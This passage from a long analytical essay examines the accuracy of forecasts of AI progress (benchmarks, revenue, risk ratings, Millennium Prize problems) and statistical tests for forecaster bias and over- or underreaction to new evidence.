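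For SWE-bench Verified, the forecast of 88% has log-odds of 1.99 and the outcome of 80.9% has log-odds of 1.44, an error of +0.55. The errors for Cybench, OSWorld and FrontierMath are −1.03, −0.57 and −0.03. The four errors average −0.27, so the bias term is 0.072. The mean squared error is 0.420, so bias accounts for about 17% of it instead of 28%.

The share falls because of SWE-bench Verified, the only benchmark on which the forecast was too high. That error is a little over half the size of the OSWorld error in percentage points, but in log-odds the two are about the same size and almost cancel out. The forecasters expected the best system to fail on 12% of the SWE-bench problems and it failed on 19%, a difference of only 7 points but large relative to the 12% they expected.

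| What is compared | Slope (β) | Bias share | Slope share | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, in points | 0.80 | 28% | 8% | 64% |
| Gains over the scores first shown, in points | −0.42 | 28% | 22% | 50% |
| Gains over the scores at the end of 2024, in points | 0.98 | 28% | 0% | 72% |
| Scores, in log-odds | 0.65 | 17% | 21% | 61% |
| Gains over the scores first shown, in log-odds | 0.69 | 17% | 18% | 64% |

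These splits are calculated from the published figures, and some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding. The last row reverses the earlier finding about gains. The rise from 2% to 40% on FrontierMath is by far the largest of the four gains in log-odds, and the forecasters predicted it almost exactly.

Using log-odds still assumes that a perfect score is possible. Epoch AI cites analyses suggesting that 5% to 10% of SWE-bench Verified problems are faulty. If a tenth were impossible to solve, the real ceiling would be 90%, and a forecast of 88% would mean that AI would solve nearly every solvable problem. Calculating the odds on that benchmark with a 90% ceiling almost triples its error, to 1.60, and reduces the bias share for the four benchmarks to practically zero.

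Percentage points are natural for estimating how many tasks a system will be able to do, while log-odds make more sense for comparing progress on benchmarks at different stages. An analyst who tries both and reports only one could make the same forecasters look more or less biased, so it is best to choose the scale before the results come in.

### What four questions can show

Suppose a forecaster has no bias and a true slope of 1, and her errors are random, equally large on average and independent of one another. If she answers thousands of questions, nearly all of her squared error will be in the residual. If she answers only four, on average a quarter of it will count as bias and another quarter as slope, leaving half in the residual.

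The split of gains over the scores first shown was 28%, 22% and 50%, almost exactly what this faultless forecaster would get on average. The bias share of 28% is therefore not evidence that the AI Digest respondents were biased, though it doesn't prove they were unbiased. A standard significance test leads to the same conclusion, because even if the forecasters were unbiased, random errors as large as theirs would produce an average error at least 6.55 points from zero about 36% of the time. The test assumes that errors on different benchmarks are independent, which is doubtful when one new model can raise several scores at once.

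The result also changes a lot if one benchmark is left out. The bias share in percentage points falls from 28% to 6% without Cybench and rises to 66% without SWE-bench Verified.

Metaculus forecasters made a different kind of error on the same four questions. An early snapshot of Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) shows a median of 65.7% from 15 people, which was 25 points too high. Similar snapshots for the other three benchmarks, with five to ten forecasters each, show medians of 70.3% for Cybench, 70.8% for OSWorld and 79.8% for SWE-bench Verified. The four medians were 2.6 points too high on average, and their slope was 2.3. They were too high on average and too close together, the reverse of the AI Digest respondents' forecasts, which were too low on average and too far apart. The Metaculus groups were tiny and the snapshots are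 undated, so the comparison is weak evidence about which crowd was better, but it shows how easily forecasts on the same four questions can suggest opposite corrections.

### Why the benchmark forecasts missed

A few dozen respondents explained their answers, and Epoch AI looked through these explanations for the causes of the larger misses. On Cybench, some respondents said the benchmark was hard but didn't extrapolate from earlier scores. Others thought AI companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking benchmark because it would bring scrutiny.

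The outdated starting score may have mattered as much. Respondents saw a score of 35%, and their median forecast was 27 points higher. If they had seen the correct figure of 45% and added the same 27 points, they would have forecast 72% and halved their error. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, notes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the final score came from Claude Opus 4.5 solving 32 of 39 tasks, Anthropic having left out one of the original 40. Each task was therefore worth about 2.6 points, which makes the score fairly coarse, and the forecast was off by about eight tasks.

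Respondents who expected very high scores on SWE-bench Verified argued that coding suited the new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and that companies were competing for the top score. Some added that benchmark scores usually approach the maximum quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI considers these arguments broadly right and is not sure why the best score stopped at 80.9%. Together, the models it had tested had solved 87% of the problems at least once, so faulty problems probably don't explain the whole gap.

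Other forecasters made the same mistake. In February 2025, ten people from a Harvard student group on AI safety gave a median forecast of 94.2% on Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified by December 31st* (2025). *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best system had reached 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

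On OSWorld, the more cautious forecasters thought AI systems would struggle to interpret what was on the screen. Epoch AI replies that a system can do much of the benchmark without the graphical interface, though few people probably knew this at the time. The optimists saw the remaining obstacles as engineering problems that more time and effort would solve. The company Simular (2025) set the record of 72.6% on December 16, about two weeks before the deadline, by having several agents attempt each task and then selecting the best attempt.

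The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly by luck. Epoch AI reports that the median was about 30 points too low among people who answered before the o3 announcement and about 10 points too high among those who answered after it. The median of everyone's answers happened to land within a point of the outcome. The timing was also lucky. In mid-October 2025 the best score on a single run was still only 29%, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), so the forecast would have been 11 points too high if the question had closed then.

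### Revenue, risk levels and public concern

The largest miss on the real-world questions was on revenue. The forecast for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined was $16 billion, and they reached $30.4 billion. Respondents may have confused annualized revenue with total revenue for the year, which would be lower for a fast-growing company. But of the 33 who explained their forecasts, only two were clearly thinking of the full year. Nine mentioned annualized revenue, and the other explanations were too vague to tell.

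A better explanation is that respondents multiplied an outdated figure. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, based on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that revenue had reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. The median forecast was 3.4 times the survey's figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given $21.8 billion. Revenue actually grew about 4.8 times. So the old figure accounts for about $6 billion of the $14.4 billion miss, and the rest came from underestimating growth. Cotra made much the same error. She writes on Planned Obsolescence that she forecast about $17 billion and at first blamed a misreading of the question, then realised that she must have multiplied the starting figure she was given.

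Many respondents also failed to allow for such a large surprise. The survey let them add a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome, but only 58% of the revenue ranges contained it. On the four percentage benchmarks, 428 of the 535 ranges contained the outcome, which is exactly 80%. The share varied from 70% on Cybench to 87% on SWE-bench Verified, and the OSWorld figure may predate Epoch AI's correction of that outcome.

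The forecasters had mixed results on OpenAI's risk ratings. They rightly thought that rises in the cybersecurity and model autonomy ratings were more likely than not, and both came early in the year. But they gave only a 30% chance of a "high" rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and Epoch AI counts that as having happened. Many respondents had argued that AI models would struggle to invent a new kind of threat. They may have been right, but a model could also reach the "high" level by giving enough help to a person with only basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have done so. The median forecast on a fourth question, about persuasion, was 40%, but it can't be scored because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

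The last question was about a monthly Gallup poll that asks Americans to name the country's most important problem. In late 2024, fewer than 0.5% named computers or advancing technology. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, but the actual figure was 0.625%. The forecasters with the highest estimates had expected job losses and worries about AI safety to attract much more attention. Epoch AI suspects that many of the others picked a small round number.

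These results make it hard to call the group generally too cautious or too bold. It forecast about half the actual revenue and more than three times the actual level of public concern.

### Short and long timelines

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to give higher benchmark forecasts than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI reports that the short-timeline group averaged −0.014 on the benchmark questions and the long-timeline group averaged +0.059. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so a difference this small could easily be chance.

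Some forecasters with short timelines did well on particular questions. The AI Futures Project, whose staff produced *AI 2027*, reports that its employees did especially well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which grew more slowly than the median forecast. Jonas Vollmer came 10th overall and Thomas Larsen 16th. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified and Larsen on RE-Bench, and both had expected more progress than there was. Cotra's forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, and much too low on revenue.

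Two people can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive, because one thinks high scores mean a system is close to doing real jobs and the other doesn't. Epoch AI sees this as a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that the most transformative AI is still several decades away.

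The AI Futures Project points out that the respondents' benchmark forecasts were about right and that their median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2030. The accuracy of the benchmark forecasts doesn't favor 2030 over later dates, because respondents who gave later dates forecast the benchmarks just as well.

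## Bias: how far and how often experts underestimated AI

Four benchmarks from one year were too few to show whether the AI Digest respondents were consistently biased in one direction. Most of the groups that made forecasts before or after them underestimated progress, and their largest errors were in mathematics. Some forecasters were too optimistic, though, mostly about robots, the reliability of AI systems and how much practical help they would give.

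The sign of an error has opposite meanings for dates and scores. Someone who forecasts 2040 for a milestone that arrives in 2030 has an error of +10 years, which means they expected too little progress.

### Steinhardt's contests, 2021 to 2023

When Steinhardt's contest opened in August 2021, the best AI system solved 6.9% of the MATH problems and scored about 44% on MMLU. The Hypermind forecasters expected 12.7% and 57.1% by June 30, 2022. The results were 50.3% and 68%, so the forecasts were too low by 37.6 and 10.9 points. *AI Forecasting One Year In* shows both results in the far upper tails of the forecasters' distributions, which means the forecasters had thought such high scores very unlikely.

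The contest also had two computer vision benchmarks. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on the one that tests whether a system understands short videos, and somewhat slower on the one that tests whether a system can still recognise images altered to fool it. Steinhardt concluded that forecasters had underestimated capabilities and slightly overestimated robustness.

The MATH error depends heavily on a single day. Google released Minerva, which scored 50.3%, on June 30, the day the question closed. The previous best was about 7%, so if the question had closed on June 29, the forecast would have been almost 6 points too high.

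Other evidence suggests that forecasters really expected slow progress on MATH. Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, about $2,500 to predict the best score in 2026. Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3% was around the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range its users could enter, which may explain part of the overconfidence. But Lifland, who had published his own forecasts for the contest, commented that even with better software the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile.

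Some forecasters did much better in the second year. The best scores on June 30, 2023 were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* puts these results at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the forecasts Steinhardt published in July 2022, so he was slightly too high on MATH and slightly too low on MMLU. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts from the same day were similar, and Steinhardt judged them a little better than his own.

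The Hypermind forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU the following summer was 72.5%, lower than the 74.2% that Steinhardt had already pointed out would come from combining two existing models. A forecaster who took part suggested two reasons in a comment on Steinhardt's post: Hypermind's traders knew less about AI, and its charts displayed the current score, which may have pulled uninformed guesses down towards it.

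### The 2022 persuasion tournament

Of the 172 questions in the XPT, 38 have resolved, including four about AI capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group assigned to what happened. QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages. The olympiad question was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

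| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If these figures are read as the chance a group gave to progress at least as fast as what happened, they should average about 50% for a group with no bias in either direction. A result at the group's median scores 50%, and results above and below the median should balance out over many questions. Both averages are well under 50%, and the superforecasters' average is extremely low.

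The institute did not calculate how likely such low averages would be by chance, but the calculation is simple if the four questions are independent. For an unbiased forecaster, each figure is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the chance that all four add up to s or less, where s is below 1, is s⁴ ÷ 24. The experts' figures add up to 0.985, which gives a chance of about 4%. The superforecasters' add up to 0.389, which gives about 0.1%. The true chances are higher because the questions are not independent, since a better language model raises scores on all of them. Even so, the superforecasters' result is hard to attribute to bad luck on four separate questions.

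The XPT participants were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and domain experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 32 times that amount and the experts' was 60 times.

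The domain experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. Their better results on AI may therefore come partly from a general optimism about their own subjects, as well as from knowing more about AI.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

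Individual participants still failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation. The medians may have been slightly better than the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule.

We can learn little about AI from the success of those rules. The institute explains that many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. On MATH, a forecast of no change made in the summer of 2021 would have been even further off than the forecasters' predictions. The gain from taking medians is also an average over all subjects, and taking medians couldn't remove a bias that most participants shared.

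One forecast that has yet to resolve looks far too low. Superforecasters and domain experts both expected the most expensive AI training run in 2030 to cost about $100 million to $180 million. Ajeya Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence in 2023 that the largest run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader who looked up the details found that the domain experts had started much higher and then lowered their forecasts after discussion with the superforecasters. If Cotra is right, that discussion made the domain experts less accurate.

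### LEAP's forecasts since 2025

LEAP's questions cover what AI can do and how much people use it. Most have deadlines between the end of 2026 and 2040, but some of the forecasts are already too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the panel, compared several of the forecasts with results up to the autumn of 2026. The table combines his results with the panel medians that the Forecasting Research Institute published. The revenue forecast comes from the superforecasters, and the others come from the experts.

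| Question | Median forecast | Result so far | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% | 94% (September 2026) | −19 points or worse |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | −19 points or worse |
| METR 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours (May 2026) | Not yet known |
| US work hours assisted by AI, 2025 | 4% | 5.7% | −1.7 points |
| OpenAI and Anthropic annualized revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion (July 2026) | −$10 billion or worse, unless revenue falls |

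Only the question on work hours has reached its deadline. Early results on the others make forecasters look more pessimistic about AI progress than they are. The best score on a benchmark can't fall, so a forecast can prove too low at any time but can't prove too high until the deadline. A fair count of misses in each direction has to wait until the other questions close.

Experts have already underestimated progress on FrontierMath by a wide margin. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that only 23% of the experts expected a score of 90% or more by 2030, and AI passed that level more than four years before the end of 2030. The general public's median was 50%. Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel, but by the end of 2025 AI had already exceeded the 32% he forecast for the end of 2026.

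The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of programming problems that changes over time, soon after the survey closed on December 20, 2025. The median expert had forecast that score for the end of 2030. Todd gives a higher score, 53%, for the end of 2025.

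These percentages come from a very small test. According to a reader's comment on the institute's post, the hard set had 15 problems at the time, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the median expert's forecast of 14% amounted to about two. The best earlier models had each solved only one problem, but together they had solved three different ones. The reader concluded that AI as a whole had improved less than the jump in the top score suggests. Five problems is still more than twice what the median expert expected by the end of 2026.

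METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software task that a system completes 80% of the time, in hours of work for a human expert. This is called the system's 80% time horizon. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that opened on April 20, 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. In under three weeks, the record had risen by 84% of the increase that experts expected by the end of the year, although METR may just have been slow to test the model.

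The forecast for work hours was too low mainly because of bad data. The organisers told the panel that AI had assisted 2% of US work hours in 2024, and the median expert expected that share to double to 4% in 2025. The researchers who had estimated 2% later revised their estimate to between 1.6% and 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. From that midpoint, the rise to the actual 2025 figure of 5.7% was only 39%. If the panel had seen the revised figure and still expected it to double, they would have forecast 8.2%, 2.5 percentage points too high. This low forecast is therefore poor evidence that experts underestimate how quickly people take up AI.

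Todd notes that he and most other forecasters were right to expect no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

### A Millennium Prize Problem

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for solving each of seven famous open problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of researchers asked when AI would solve a long-standing problem such as one of these, and the median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, which makes the signed error about +28 years. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

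The LEAP experts answered a similar question in 2025. Their median forecast was a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, rising to 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Their forecasts for 2030 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving at least 50% and another quarter giving 10% or less.

The optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might do it within a year and a half. One panelist on the other side quoted the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Hassabis was nearly right about the timing, though another company announced the solution.

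Many doubters thought AI could apply known techniques but not invent the new ideas that these problems needed. A mathematician on the panel wrote that existing systems could get new results, but only ones that top mathematicians would find very easy. Todd forecast 7% by the end of 2027 for a similar reason. He expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having an original insight.

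The LEAP forecast for 2027 may still score well. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that a problem counts as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, which it will not do until at least two years after publication. He therefore gave 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. A solution from September 2026 cannot qualify before September 2028. The 2027 question should resolve as no, and the experts' 10% will get an excellent Brier score of 0.01, even though AI solved the problem more than a year before the deadline.

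This makes the 10% hard to interpret. Some panelists may have given a low number because they had read the rules and knew about the two-year wait, and others because they doubted AI. The 2024 survey is clearer evidence of underestimation, since a two-year wait can't explain a 28-year error.

### Forecasts that were too optimistic

Some of the field's founders overestimated AI. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, so their error on chess was −29 years. That is about as large as the 2024 researchers' error on the Millennium problems, but in the other direction.

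On Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes AI researchers' forecasts in the 2016 survey as reasonably well calibrated overall, but AI progressed more slowly than the researchers expected in games and robotics and faster in language and programming. The errors on language were larger in the next survey, in 2022. Respondents expected AI to take years to write a high-school history essay or to answer simple factual questions better than an expert, but OpenAI's ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months.

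*AI 2027* is the best-known recent forecast of very fast progress. The AI Futures Project, which wrote it, has since graded it by comparing how fast each measure moved with the pace in the scenario, where 100% means exactly on schedule. In early 2026 the project put the overall pace at about 65%, so a year of predicted progress was taking about 18 months. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%, but nearly half of them are about computing power, and the project didn't want that one subject to dominate.

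Like the AI Digest respondents, the scenario predicted too much progress on SWE-bench Verified. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up the writing of research software. Its accuracy on METR's time horizon depends on which forecast is used. Progress was 66% as fast as the published graph predicted, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a typical fast run of the model behind the graph, progress was 104% as fast.

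Todd reports that a later grading by the project raised the overall pace to between 70% and 90% of what was predicted, so a year of predicted progress would take 13 to 17 months. The scenario greatly underestimated revenue. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, but Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year at that time.

*AI 2027* describes the outcome its authors considered most likely, not their median forecast, so a pace below 100% is also roughly what they should have expected. A milestone can arrive decades late but only a few years early, so its most likely date is usually earlier than its median date. A forecaster who thinks 2027 is the most likely year may still put the chance of a later date above 50%.

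The leaders of AI companies have also been too optimistic, but by less than their critics supposed. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took between six and 18 months. Anthropic's chief executive forecast that AI would do 90% of coding within six months, a forecast one LEAP panelist called a "fantastic dud". The leaders' more important forecasts can't be scored yet, since many leaders expect AI to match or surpass people sometime between 2026 and 2029.

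The clearest case of experts expecting too much of AI is a trial that METR ran in 2025. Experienced open-source programmers worked on tasks in projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI tools on each task. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that the tools would cut the time per task by almost 40%, but tasks took 19% longer with the tools. The programmers had also expected to save time, and afterwards they still believed that they had.

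METR's follow-up in early 2026 suggested a speed-up instead, but METR considered the estimate unreliable because many programmers were by then unwilling to do some of their tasks without AI. The first result therefore applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people who already knew their code extremely well. Still, it shows that experts can underestimate benchmark scores while overestimating how much the same systems help people at work.

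### Why forecasters expected too little

Todd thinks he made two mistakes in his early forecasts. One was to assume that benchmark scores rise in a straight line. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%. If someone sees the first step and expects the same two-point gain from 10%, their forecast of 12% will be far too low.

Thinking in percentage points instead of log-odds can explain only part of the misses in Steinhardt's first contest. On MATH, the real gain was 7.5 times the predicted gain in percentage points and 3.9 times the predicted gain in log-odds (2.61 against 0.67). On MMLU, the real gain was nearly twice the predicted gain on either scale.

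FrontierMath fits Todd's explanation better, but only if the trend starts from the 2% score in November 2024. Extending the rise from that score to 29% in mid-October 2025 gives about 57% for September 2026 in a straight line and about 90% in log-odds, close to the real score of 94%. But someone who started from o3's 24% in December 2024 would have seen very little progress over the next ten months and would have predicted about 35% on either scale.

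Forecasters can also underestimate a cause of progress or leave it out. In 2020 Cotra built an influential model of when AI would transform the economy, and she was close on how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, and later estimates were nearer 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by 3.7 and the second by 243. She had taken her figure mainly from a study of a single image-recognition task that was already easy for AI, and progress turned out to be faster on harder tasks. She had said she was least sure about this part of the model.

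Steinhardt's second forecast shows that omissions don't always lead to underestimates. He listed ways that scores on MATH might improve and expected only some of them to happen. Most of them did, and he had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. But he had also not considered that the next record-holder might get less specialised training in mathematics than Minerva, as it did. These mistakes partly cancelled out, and his forecast was slightly too high.

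A third explanation is base rates, or how often something has happened in the past. Many of the more doubtful LEAP panelists pointed out that people had solved only one Millennium problem in 25 years. If solutions arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one within t years is 1 − e^(−t/25). The table compares this chance with the panel's forecasts, counting from mid-2025.

| By the end of | Years | Chance at the old rate | Median expert |
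|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2.5 | 10% | 10% |
| 2030 | 5.5 | 20% | 20% |
| 2040 | 15.5 | 46% | 60% |

The first two forecasts exactly match the old rate, as though AI would make no difference before 2030. This may be a coincidence, because the median combines people who relied on the base rate with people who ignored it. Mayland thought even a rate of one in 25 years was too high, since mathematicians had worked on the problems for about a century on average. He still gave 40% for 2030, mainly because he took Hassabis's statement seriously.

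Forecasters could have started from a base rate and still given a score of 50% on MATH a reasonable chance. A reader of Steinhardt's first post suggested checking how quickly scores usually rise after a benchmark comes out. On LAMBADA, an earlier language test, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost the same jump as on MATH.

Todd's other mistake was similar. In early 2025 he could see that AI had improved faster since 2024, but not whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. If both trends seemed equally likely, the midpoint minimised his expected squared error, even though it would be wrong whichever trend continued. Cotra's mid-January forecast for METR's 50% time horizon also looked clearly too low by early March, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026).

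### Which groups leaned most

In 2022 superforecasters expected slower AI progress than AI experts did, but in LEAP the difference has almost disappeared, and on some questions it has reversed. When asked when AI would reach an 80% time horizon of eight hours, the median superforecaster answered 2028 and the median expert 2030. Superforecasters also expect AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of the sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, while experts expect 25%.

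Todd nevertheless ranks superforecasters and the general public as the groups that underestimated AI most over the past 18 months. The public underestimated it more than superforecasters did on most capability questions, and predicted 2037 for the eight-hour horizon. Among experts, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found only small differences between computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy researchers, so choosing experts from another profession would probably not have removed the bias.

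Experts and the more cautious forecasters now disagree mainly about how fast AI will spread in the physical world. Self-driving cars provided about 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. The median LEAP expert expects 7.3% in 2027, which would require the share to triple every year. Mayland expects it to double every year and reach only 2.2%, because companies have to build the cars and get permission city by city. He thinks the experts assume cars will spread as quickly as AI improves.

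## Reaction to new evidence: too much or too little

Forecasters who expect too little progress at first can still end up close to the truth if they revise enough as results come in. Most AI surveys ask each question only once, so they can't show whether people do this. But some forecasters have answered the same question several times, and economists have two tests of whether such revisions are too small or too large. One test compares revisions with the errors that remain after them. The other uses only a record of how a probability has changed, so it can be applied without knowing the outcome.

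### Comparing revisions with errors

The revision test needs two forecasts of the same quantity and the outcome. An analyst collects many such cases and fits a straight line:

outcome − latest forecast = a + b × (latest forecast − previous forecast)

The left side is the signed error with its sign reversed, so it is positive when the forecast was too low. Forecasters know how much they have just revised. If the size and direction of the revision helped predict their remaining error, they could use it to improve the forecast, so b is zero for someone who uses her information well.

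A positive b means underreaction. Suppose people raise a benchmark forecast from 40% to 50%, and results in such cases average 55%. They should have raised it by 15 points instead of 10, and b is 0.5. A negative b means overreaction. If results average 45% instead, b is −0.5. When a is zero, the best revision is (1 + b) times the one people made. Dan, who revised his four benchmark forecasts by twice as much as he should have, has a b of −0.5.

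### How a group can underreact while its members overreact

Economists have run this test many times on the Survey of Professional Forecasters. About 40 forecasters answer it each quarter, predicting US growth, inflation and other quantities for the current quarter and the next four. In 2015 Coibion and Gorodnichenko found a positive slope for the average forecast, which means underreaction. In 2020 Bordalo and colleagues ran the same regression on individual forecasts and found mostly negative slopes, which means overreaction. *Overconfidence in Private Information Explains Biases in Professional Forecasts* (Adam, Kuang and Xie, 2025) shows both patterns across 14 variables. The individual slope was clearly positive for only two, the unemployment rate and the interest rate on three-month Treasury bills.

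The same forecasters can produce both results. Suppose everyone expects a benchmark score of 50, and the outcome will be 60. Each forecaster gets a private hint, equal to the outcome plus a random error. The forecasters know from experience that these errors are typically as large as the surprises in the outcomes, so each should move halfway from 50 towards her hint. The errors cancel out across the group, so the average hint is 60. The average forecast is only 55, so the group has underreacted even though no member has made a mistake.

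Now suppose each forecaster thinks the errors in her hints are only half as large as they really are. She will move 80% of the way towards her hint. The average forecast is then 58, which is still too low, but each member now overreacts to her own hint. Over many questions like this one, the slopes would be:

| Weight on own hint | b for individuals | b for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (correct) | 0 | 1 |
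| 80% (overconfident) | −0.38 | 0.25 |

Adam and his co-authors favor this explanation. They estimate that professional forecasters underestimate the typical error in their private information by a factor of two to five. The same forecasters stay too close to their own earlier forecasts and, for most variables, respond too little to public news such as newly released statistics.

Broer and Kohlhas, in *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior*, also blame overconfidence. They found that inflation forecasters overreact to some public information, including the previous round's average forecast, and underreact to other public information. Careless forecasting can also make b negative for individuals, because noise in the latest forecast moves the revision and the error in opposite directions.

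Most published AI forecasts are medians of groups, so a median that repeatedly moves too little doesn't show that the people behind it are slow to change their minds. Economists would expect to see overreaction in the forecasts of individuals, such as Ajeya Cotra.

### The movement test

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) presents a test of whether people update probabilities rationally, based on the idea that people who change their minds a lot should, on average, be learning a lot. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the probability. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain.

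For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. To see why, take a single revision from p to q. The movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A rational forecaster can't expect to revise in a particular direction. If she expected to say 70% next month, she should say 70% now. The average value of q is therefore p, so the right side averages zero. It also averages zero for each later revision, and so does the total over all revisions.

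Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 40% chance, then revises it to 60%, 35% and 65%. The changes are 0.20, −0.25 and 0.30, and their squares add up to 0.04 + 0.0625 + 0.09 = 0.1925. Her uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), has fallen from 0.24 to 0.2275, a drop of only 0.0125. The sum of her squared changes is about 15 times what that drop would justify on average.

A single path that looks like overreaction doesn't prove it, because belief movement and uncertainty reduction need to be equal only on average. In an example from Augenblick and Rabin, two politicians take turns risking a gaffe that would lose them the election. Each has a 25% chance of a gaffe on each turn. Until one happens, a rational observer's probability that a given politician will win keeps switching between 3/7 and 4/7. There is a 42% chance that three turns pass without a gaffe, in which case the observer has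 changed her mind three times and is exactly as uncertain as when she started. In the other cases a gaffe settles the election sooner and her uncertainty falls by more than her beliefs move, so the two are equal on average.

A single path would have to move much more than the one above to suggest that a forecaster overreacted. By Augenblick and Rabin's formula, a rational forecaster who starts at 40% has at most a 5% chance of total movement above 2.64 by the time the question resolves. The path above would have total movement of 0.315 if the milestone happened and 0.615 if it didn't. A single path also can't show that someone moved too little, because a rational forecaster can drift towards certainty in tiny steps.

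If a rational forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, their probability can later reach 50% at most one time in five. If it reached 50% more often, the event would happen more than 10% of the time.

The test becomes useful when an analyst can pool many questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 people who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who revised their forecasts a lot on one question tended to do so on others. Random reporting errors also add movement, but they could explain the whole 20% only if people's stated probabilities had scattered over a range of nearly 50 percentage points.

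The test does not detect some mistakes. A forecaster who ignores a piece of news can pass, because her forecasts may be reasonable for someone who never saw it. A revision that starts at exactly 50% never counts against the forecaster, because 2p − 1 is then zero.

Analysts also can't use the test on a list of expected dates alone. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, could be very likely for some rational forecaster. A slight change in the probability of a very distant date can move the expected date by decades. An analyst would also need to know how uncertain the forecaster was about each date.

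### Researchers' dates for human-level AI

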